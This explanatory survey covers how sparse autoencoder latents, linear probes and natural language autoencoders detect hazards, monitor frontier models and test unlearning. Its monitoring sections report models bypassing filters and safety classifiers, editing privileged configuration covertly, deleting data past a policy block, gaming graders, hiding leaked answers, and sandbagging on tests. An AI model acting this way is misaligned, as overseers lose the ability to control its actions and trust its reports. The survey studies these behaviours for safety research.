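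Other results confirm that raw probes lose accuracy on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, but all fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a new dataset. The probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

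### Latents that miss matching text

A label based on the texts that activate a latent gives little information about the texts the latent misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this for thousands of latents in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it, asked a language model to write ten similar passages, and counted how many of those also activated it. The language model wasn't given a label, so a bad label couldn't distort the result.

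They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents they could test scored well. But of 1,347 latents with very good labels, 82 (about 6 percent) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were fair tests, human judges compared some of the missed passages with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for passages that did activate the latent.

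Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of SAE the team tested. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A developer who enlarges a dictionary to get a more precise hazard latent may therefore end up with one that misses more hazardous inputs.

The problem could be larger for rare hazards. The method requires 15 activating passages from two million tokens, so it leaves out latents active less than about once in 130,000 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled passed this filter and one other. A latent can also score high without covering everything its label suggests. The "living room" latent would probably score well, because a model shown English examples would write new ones in English.

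### Rare hazards and false alarms

As with the invented pathogen monitor, most of a detector's flags will be wrong if hazardous exchanges are rare enough, whatever input it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous, and that a detector flags 90 percent of hazardous exchanges and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In ten million exchanges, it would flag 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

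Raising the hit rate to 99 percent would add only nine correct flags and leave all 10,000 false ones, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would remove 9,000 of the false ones. AUROC is a poor measure here because it covers every possible threshold, and a developer can use only the few with very low false alarm rates.

A second detector can reduce the flags to a manageable number. If it kept 95 percent of the correct flags and only 1 percent of the false ones, about 86 correct and 100 false flags would remain. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes, because a second detector that wrongly flags the same virology questions as the first would remove few of the false flags.

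Harmless use of technical terms is a known source of false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that a few high-scoring words could cause probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse to flag an otherwise harmless conversation. Their probe averages the scores of the eight most suspicious short stretches of text, so one alarming term is not enough to trigger a flag. With false alarms held at 1 percent, it caught 36 percent more hazardous exchanges than strong existing probes (a rise from 50 to 68 percent, for example, would be a 36 percent gain). A false alarm rate of 1 percent would still produce about 100,000 false flags in the example above.

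### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Google's probes look for requests that could help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that the findings informed probes now running in Gemini products. Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The table compares a simple linear probe, the team's selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the text itself:

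| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless short security prompts | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

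The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 990 each score −1. The average is −0.89, which looks harmless. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here would be 10. Using a maximum can cause false alarms, since a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score. A linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2 percent for the selected probe.

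The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, because the model has already computed the activations. Google's team also combined the two by sending only the cases where the probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8 percent of cases gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Such a combination could achieve lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

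Anthropic's detectors cover CBRN weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ran separate language models on the conversation. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement whose first stage is a linear probe on the activations of all the model's layers.

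The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a high harm score. The team therefore averages scores over 16 tokens and, in training, gives the most weight to the places where the harm score is highest. The team compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information. About 1.4 percent of attacks got past the probe when each detector was set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. That was better than the smaller of two fine-tuned text classifiers and almost as good as the larger, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

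Averaging the probe's score with the larger text classifier's score worked much better than using either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which fits the idea that a second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes. In the full system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two.

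In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges on for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as checking every exchange with a single text classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. In about 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, participants found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but they found no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

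Those tests measure how well the system resists determined users, but not what share of real hazards it catches or how many of its refusals are correct. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 5,000 refusals in ten million exchanges. If only 100 of those exchanges were hazardous, as in the earlier example, at least 4,900 refusals would be mistakes. Any of these detectors can also become less accurate when someone optimises inputs or training against it.

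### Finding what nobody labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs' bad results come from detection tasks and their good results from discovery tasks. In detection, a person names the concept first, so a probe can learn it directly. In discovery, the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, such as those that predict whether readers will click on a headline. An SAE provides a list of candidates to test, which a probe can't do.

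Inspecting SAE latents has already improved detectors by exposing flaws in their training data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. They corrected this and similar flaws before the final tests, so SAEs contributed to the success of the probes that outperformed them.

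Kantamneni and colleagues found two more examples. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a strong latent responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 percent of them. On mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than ordinary logistic regression.

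Simpler tools could have found both flaws. The researchers also found the punctuation problem by running their ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at what it scored highest. The SAE's advantage is partly convenience, since many of its latents already have labels. The SAE can also separate several patterns that a probe combines into one score.

Features can also be unstable and still be useful for discovery. Once a latent points to a flaw, the developer can confirm it by reading the examples, and a second training run might expose a flaw that the first one missed.

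Even after finding a flaw, a developer may not be able to repair the detector by removing the latents involved. Fomin measured how much each latent's weight in a classifier shrank when one dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 most heavily weighted latents, 14 on Llama and 22 on Gemma lost at least half their weight or changed sign, which suggests that they partly tracked which dataset an example came from. But removing the 14 Llama latents changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried similar information. The developer still has to collect more varied examples, including harmless conversations that use the same technical language as hazardous ones.

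## What have developers found when they monitor frontier models with features?

Anthropic has used features to find suspicious behavior in training records, including some that went unacknowledged in the model's own text. In its published accounts, it doesn't report how often the monitoring missed such behavior or raised false alarms. Later in 2026, it moved much of this work from SAE latents to trained probes and a tool that describes activations in words. Nearly all of Anthropic's examples concern a model's behavior, such as deceiving people or breaking rules, and few bear on its capabilities.

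### How the Mythos Preview monitor worked

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed SAE latents among several experimental tools for investigating particular behaviours. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, described a larger role for latents. Anthropic now used them to help choose which transcripts to investigate. A transcript is the record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, commands and replies.

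The team trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model. An automated pipeline then wrote pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for concepts including reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (signs that the model represents its situation as a test). Researchers added latents they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

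During post-training, the team periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each latent's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this peak was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which a latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. After another round of filtering, people read the most concerning clusters.

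With a cut-off at the 99th percentile, each latent flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts even if nothing is wrong. If the list had 20 latents that were active independently, about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one cut-off ($1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$), so most of the sorting would happen later, when Claude and then people read the text.

The same cut-off can also miss common problems. If 5 percent of transcripts in both training and the calibration set contained reward hacking, a latent that ranked every transcript perfectly would still flag only the top 1 percent and miss four-fifths of the cases.

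Anthropic gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for this pipeline. It presents three of many episodes as case studies and as evidence that the approach can be useful. These episodes show that the monitor found real problems, but to estimate how many it missed, people would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor exposed, but it never used latent activations as a direct training signal. If it had rewarded the model for keeping a deception latent inactive, the model might have learned to deceive without activating that latent. Fixing a faulty task also changes what the model learns, but it puts much less pressure on the latent.

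### What the latents picked up

In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training task had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so a check on the outcome alone would probably have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as wrong.

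In another flagged episode, the model could not finish a web browser task with the tools provided. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, while latents for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.

The clearest case of latents providing information that the text did not comes from a separate investigation of coding sessions inside the company. A safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, but then left a place for the setting in the script and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked this attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

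Even in this case, the latents did not establish what the model was doing. A second tool, which translates activations into short descriptions, suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the circumvention of a check, but not any judgement that circumventing it was wrong, although the word "secrecy" implies such a judgement.

The timing of activations can also help distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehavior. In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It then submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, but latents for cheating and for having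 privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The researchers infer that the search was an accident. That is plausible, but the SAE may have had no latent for the relevant concept.

### Why a high reading is hard to interpret

Anthropic found that a more active hazard latent does not always mean a harmful act is more likely. It studied a session in which a user asked for a signed code change, which the model could not make without login credentials. The model searched files for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at several points in the session.

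The researchers then reran the session while turning this latent up or down. When they turned it down, the model searched less for credentials and tried ordinary methods instead. But turning it up moderately also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more common, while a larger one led to refusals.

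They suggest that such latents carry both the idea of a transgression and a negative judgement of it. A weak activation may make the idea more prominent, while a strong one may trigger a refusal. As evidence, they found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the risky-code latent were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", though even the closest had a similarity of only about 0.13. If they are right, a high reading could come just before the model refuses to do something dangerous. A monitor can still send transcripts with high readings to a reviewer, but it cannot treat the reading as a measure of risk.

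Unexpectedly, directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, than in similar harmless cases, and directions for negative emotions were less active. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. A monitor that tracks only latents for guilt, deception and danger could therefore miss the internal state that most often comes before this kind of mistake.

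The team also studied how misconduct changed during post-training. It cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most from the pretrained model to the final one, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. The researchers had little success tracing these changes to individual latents. The causal effects of latents often changed during post-training, and a latent's effect on behaviour had no clear relation to how much its activity had shifted. Searching the training data for telltale phrases sometimes explained more.

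Resetting the threshold for each new version would not solve this, because the same activation could promote an act at one checkpoint and inhibit it at another, even if the latent keeps its label and scale. To follow a risk through training, a developer would have to repeat the steering experiments at each checkpoint as well as track how active the latent is.

### Describing activations in words

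The SAE also lacked at least one concept that the researchers wanted to track. In one training task, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and defined an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, apparently to fool an automated check. In another, it deleted a test file that its changes had broken, without reporting it. In both cases, the tool that describes activations in words repeatedly mentioned a grader. In the second case, the researchers found latents for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

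Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how this tool works. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations, as an SAE does, but passes them through a written description instead of a list of latents. One language model, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $x$ in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. A second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only those passages and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the average error small:

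$$\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert^2$$

Both models begin as copies of the network under study (the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $x$ comes from). The researchers first train them on text summaries written by another model, and the reconstructions then account for about 30 to 40 percent of the variation in activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, which raises the figure to 60 to 80 percent. The error term doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and without the initial training on summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

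An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so it has no latents to match between training runs, and no general latent that could split or lose cases to a more specific one. A description could be worded in other ways, but this seems mostly harmless, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The verbalizer can also combine words to express a concept for which an SAE might have no latent.

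What an NLA reveals can also depend on when its training stops and which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Mentions of this hidden motive rose sharply about halfway through NLA training and then fell back, for reasons the researchers don't understand. An NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned the motive, though it often mentioned the particular errors the model exploited.

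The same test compared NLAs with SAEs as tools for an AI agent investigating the altered model. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data. SAE latents did not reliably help in any set-up. They revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. In earlier work, an SAE had helped when its training data included the documents used to alter the model, which again suggests that SAEs struggle with concepts that are rare in their training text. However, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its verbalizer may have drawn partly on what it had already learned from those documents.

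### Invented detail

The main new error in NLA outputs is invented content. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. An SAE latent can have a misleading label, but its value is a simple calculation from the activation, whereas a verbalizer is a full language model that can add plausible details or inferences beyond what the activation contains.

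Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims that NLA descriptions made about the input text and check each one. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training.

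These checks cover only claims about the text. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" by reading the text, and a safety team most wants to rely on statements of this kind. The researchers therefore tested whether such statements became more or less common when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the description of any sampled token referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 percent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic left the rate the same or lowered it.

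These results are good evidence that NLAs detect something real, but NLAs do not provide a calibrated measure of it. On one evaluation, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model's own text expressed it. The NLA's descriptions sometimes omitted this awareness even for tokens right next to an explicit statement about being tested.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, because each description requires generating about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, roughly the most the researchers consider practical for a single transcript. An NLA is therefore better suited to examining transcripts that a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged.

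### How practice changed during 2026

The system cards for later models describe this division of labour:

| Model and date | What selected the transcripts | What examined them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | SAE latents, on periodic samples from post-training | Claude and people, with SAE latents and verbal descriptions for case studies |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Trained probes, on every transcript for most of post-training | Claude and people, with an investigating agent that mainly used an NLA |
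| Opus 5, July | Monitors of behaviour | An investigating agent with an NLA, then people |

Monitoring of activations grew between April and June, but SAE latents became less central to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. As before, the company did not use the scores as a direct training signal. Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs but failed. Either the SAEs had no suitable latents or the labelling method was inadequate, and the researchers think both problems may arise because the concept is a complex combination of simpler ones.

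Developers still had to interpret what a probe flagged. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution in a project's history and presented the result as ordinary engineering. In another case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model then split the address into fragments to get past the filter, while its visible reasoning called this a test of whether the network was reachable. The NLA described the fragments as a trick to bypass the filter.

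Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5, describes using NLAs to examine transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. The activations came from an earlier snapshot, not the released model. In one transcript, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround without asking permission. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as having approved the deletion, though nobody had. If the descriptions were accurate, the model acted on a mistaken belief rather than deliberately violating the policy, and those problems need different remedies. But NLAs invent details, so the imagined approval could also be the NLA's own error. White-box findings for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, were similar and again included fabrication that the model appeared to represent as fabrication.

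### Conduct and capability

These monitors look for deception, rule-breaking, reward hacking and signs of distress. The published Mythos Preview list does not mention knowledge of pathogens or skill at writing exploits. The Google and OpenAI detectors covered in the previous section also have a different purpose, which is to find harmful requests, harmful text or false answers.

Anthropic relied on other methods to judge what Mythos Preview could do. For biology, these included expert red teaming, automated tests and a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The evidence it cited came from test suites such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz.

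One transcript from an early version of Mythos Preview shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. The model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to insert code that would run with higher privileges into a configuration file, and it made the code disable itself afterwards. Latents for backdoors, concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it worked. They suggest that the model represented its actions as covert, although it said the clean-up was meant to keep later file comparisons tidy. But the best evidence that it could devise such an exploit was the code itself, which was visible in the transcript.

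## Can features show what a model is able to do?

Features can show that a model is processing a hazardous topic, and experiments that remove features have linked some of them to hazardous knowledge. But they are poor evidence of whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and failing to find such a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Developers still have to test what a model can do. When a model hides an ability, further training has so far revealed more of it than features have.

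### Topic, knowledge, ability and use

An active hazard latent might indicate any of four things, and each calls for different evidence. The example here is a buffer overflow, a common software bug that attackers exploit:

| What the latent might indicate | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The text mentions buffer overflows | A latent or probe that works on new labelled texts |
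| Knowledge | The model can explain how an overflow lets an attacker run code | Correct answers to questions, however someone words them |
| Ability | The model can write a working exploit for an unfamiliar program | Working exploits in tests |
| Use | The model is writing such an exploit now | The code and commands in the transcript |

An active latent for a topic doesn't show that the model has a related ability. A model needs to represent cyberattacks just to translate a news story about one. As an earlier section explained, even a network with random weights could have an accurate latent for the word "anthrax".

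A model can also have an ability without a latent dedicated to it. To write an exploit, a model has to read code, track where data sits in memory, do arithmetic, interpret error messages and stick to a plan. It uses the features for these skills in ordinary programming too, and the danger comes from using them together.

What a model can do also depends on how reliable it is. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model has to get each one right. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the attack 12 percent of the time ($0.9^{20}$), while one that succeeds 99 percent of the time completes it 82 percent of the time. Both models could have the same latents with the same labels.

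### Removing knowledge through features

If suppressing a latent makes a model fail questions about a hazard, the latent has some causal connection to the answers. Most such experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25 percent right.

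*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* was an early attempt, using two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. The original Gemma 2B scored 44 percent on the biology questions, but it answered only 13.5 percent of them correctly in every ordering.

One latent in that model responded to text about evolution, natural selection and mutation. The researchers changed its value while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing. When they set it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model switched to a wrong answer and gave it more than 99 percent probability. A model that had lost the knowledge would presumably have become unsure, so the intervention may have pushed the model toward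 a different answer without removing what it knew. The latent is also an example of an ordinary feature supporting an answer on a hazard test.

In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing 10 to 20 latents removed about as many correct answers as RMU, a method that retrains the weights to disrupt activations on hazardous text, but it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers also tried using the latents only as triggers and pushing the activations in random directions. This worked much less well than suppression in Gemma 2 2B, but just as well in the original Gemma 2B. In the original model, the latents may have mainly detected the topic, and any large disturbance may then have produced wrong answers.

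Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, make topic detection an explicit part of the method. They measure the share of a prompt's tokens on which any selected latent is active. If that share exceeds a level that only 5 percent of ordinary texts reach, they set the latents to a large negative value. On biology questions that Gemma 2 2B had reliably answered correctly, this cut accuracy to 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for RMU and 59 percent for the 2024 method. All three kept about 99 percent of the model's accuracy on a selection of unrelated questions.

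Neither SAE method changes the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) likewise lowered another model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent by redirecting its activations. The same weights can therefore appear to contain or lack the tested knowledge, depending on whether the intervention is on.

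Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, aimed for a lasting change. They find latents that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then fine-tune the model to keep them inactive on the hazardous text. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on biology were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions | 68.3% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary biology questions | 76.8% | 74.1% |
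| MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Fluency when writing about biology (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 0.77 |

The model lost most of its advantage over guessing, and its score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 41.0 to 29.4 percent. It kept nearly all its other knowledge but wrote noticeably worse.

Two of the latents this method selected in Gemma 2 2B had harmless labels, so someone who searched the labels for hazards would have missed them. One had a label about flowers but was also active on text about viruses replicating. The other had a label about financial crises but was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism.

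WMDP scores are also an imperfect measure of dangerous capability. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. Even the questions that do test dangerous knowledge only measure whether a model can recognise a correct statement, not whether it can carry out an attack.

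### Does the knowledge come back?

A model that fails questions about hazardous subjects may still have the knowledge to answer them. Researchers check for this by training the model a little more on the subject and testing it again.

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to edit a model's weights directly. Their method, PISCES, finds the weight vectors that contain a concept's latents and reverses that part of each vector. They tested it on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. Accuracy on questions about the concepts fell to 14 percent of its original level in Gemma 2 2B and 8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

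They then retrained the models on text about each concept, leaving out any passage that answered a test question. Accuracy returned to 52 percent of its original level in Gemma and 65 percent in Llama. The models could have inferred some answers from related facts, but much of the knowledge had probably remained in the models. Four methods that did not use SAEs did worse on Llama, with accuracy returning to between 93 and 103 percent of its original level.

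PISCES worked best when the SAE had latents that clearly matched the concept, as it did for golf and baseball. It worked less well for uranium, which had no such latents. If SAEs also represent rare hazards poorly, the method will work least well on the concepts for which developers most need it.

Part of the remaining knowledge may lie outside the layers that these methods edit. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, looked at token embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. They removed 18 concepts with existing methods, alone and combined with their own edit to the embeddings. Before removal, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84 percent of the questions correctly:

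| Method | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP and embedding edit | 27% | 52% |
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU and embedding edit | 22% | 47% |
| Matrix factorisation and embedding edit | 29% | 35% |

The score immediately after removal was a poor guide to how much capability remained. After RMU, the model scored at chance, but retraining restored most of its accuracy. The method that best withstood retraining used matrix factorisation, another way of splitting activations into components, instead of an SAE.

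CRISP trains a model to keep selected latents inactive, but retraining could still recover much of the targeted knowledge. So a developer can't treat inactive latents as proof that the knowledge is gone. But the retraining tests covered mostly everyday concepts, and hazardous knowledge might be easier or harder to restore.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, an informal study, tried to undo this with latents. It tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 WMDP questions. The model scored 58.6 percent normally and 15.6 percent when the prompt threatened to shut it down for being too competent and told it to answer incorrectly.

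They then steered the model with 15 latents, turning each one up and down at two strengths. Five concerned deception or testing, five concerned expertise or following instructions, and five were unrelated. They measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

The best result, 26.3 percent, came from turning down an unrelated latent for probability problems about random selection. A latent for misrepresenting one's true capability came second at 24.7 percent, and one for Japanese emoticons reached about 22 percent. Adding a sentence that told the model it was in deployment and had nothing to fear recovered 83.3 percent.

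A recovery of 26.3 percent corresponds to an accuracy of about 27 percent, roughly what guessing would give. Steering may have stopped the model from avoiding correct answers, without getting it to use its knowledge.

The original score of 15.6 percent was already a sign that the model was deliberately underperforming. Guessing on 1,000 questions would almost never produce a score that low, so if the answers were valid, the model must have known many of the correct ones in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how psychologists use this principle to catch patients who fake memory problems, but it reports that small models told to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A more capable model could also aim for a plausible score.

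*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside collaborators. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, but Oak only on computer security challenges. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators.

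The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The probes had given Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, but the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. They had some reason for caution, because the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, habits that the other team had given to Oak and one honest model. The probes gave Oak no higher deception scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

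The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. On test questions, the most active latents in Cedar and Oak included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. A latent for acknowledging that information may be incorrect was more active in Cedar on tests than in ordinary chat, but its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar was underperforming.

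The *unmodified* Llama could have raised suspicion too. Its most active latent on the tests concerned refusing an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. The researchers still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped the investigators.

### Further training compared with internal methods

In the second phase of the game, the investigators could also train the models. They fine-tuned four of the five, each time on a single correct solution to a test question, then measured performance on the whole test. Cedar scored even higher than it had with the password, and the investigators identified it correctly. They did not have time to fine-tune Oak on the security challenges. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

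Training was better at revealing ability than at identifying deception. One model that was not hiding its ability gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the investigators continued to suspect it. In the end, they classified only two of the five models correctly. But a developer can still use the higher score to judge how dangerous a model is, whether the model was hiding its ability or just needed an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging for now, instead of relying on detection.

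This approach requires the developer to have a correct solution to the kind of task being tested, since training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the security challenges. For open-ended research, perhaps nobody can provide one. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might also resist training more than a password-locked model does, for example by performing well only when it recognises that it is in training.

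A more recent internal method gives better results than SAE steering but does not use features. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It measures which heads' outputs varied together when a model answered honestly and when it deliberately answered badly.

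In all four models tested, groups of heads that normally worked together became less connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered more performance than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. The same measurements improved existing methods, including some that retrain the weights. However, the team found these heads by comparing a known honest condition with a known dishonest one, and an auditor who suspects sandbagging may not have an honest condition.

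### Claims that a hazard is absent

If a developer searches an SAE and finds no latent for making nerve agents, the model may still have that capability. One reason is that the search covers only the part of the model's activations that the SAE reconstructs. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the missing part could be up to 35 percent of the variation in activations.

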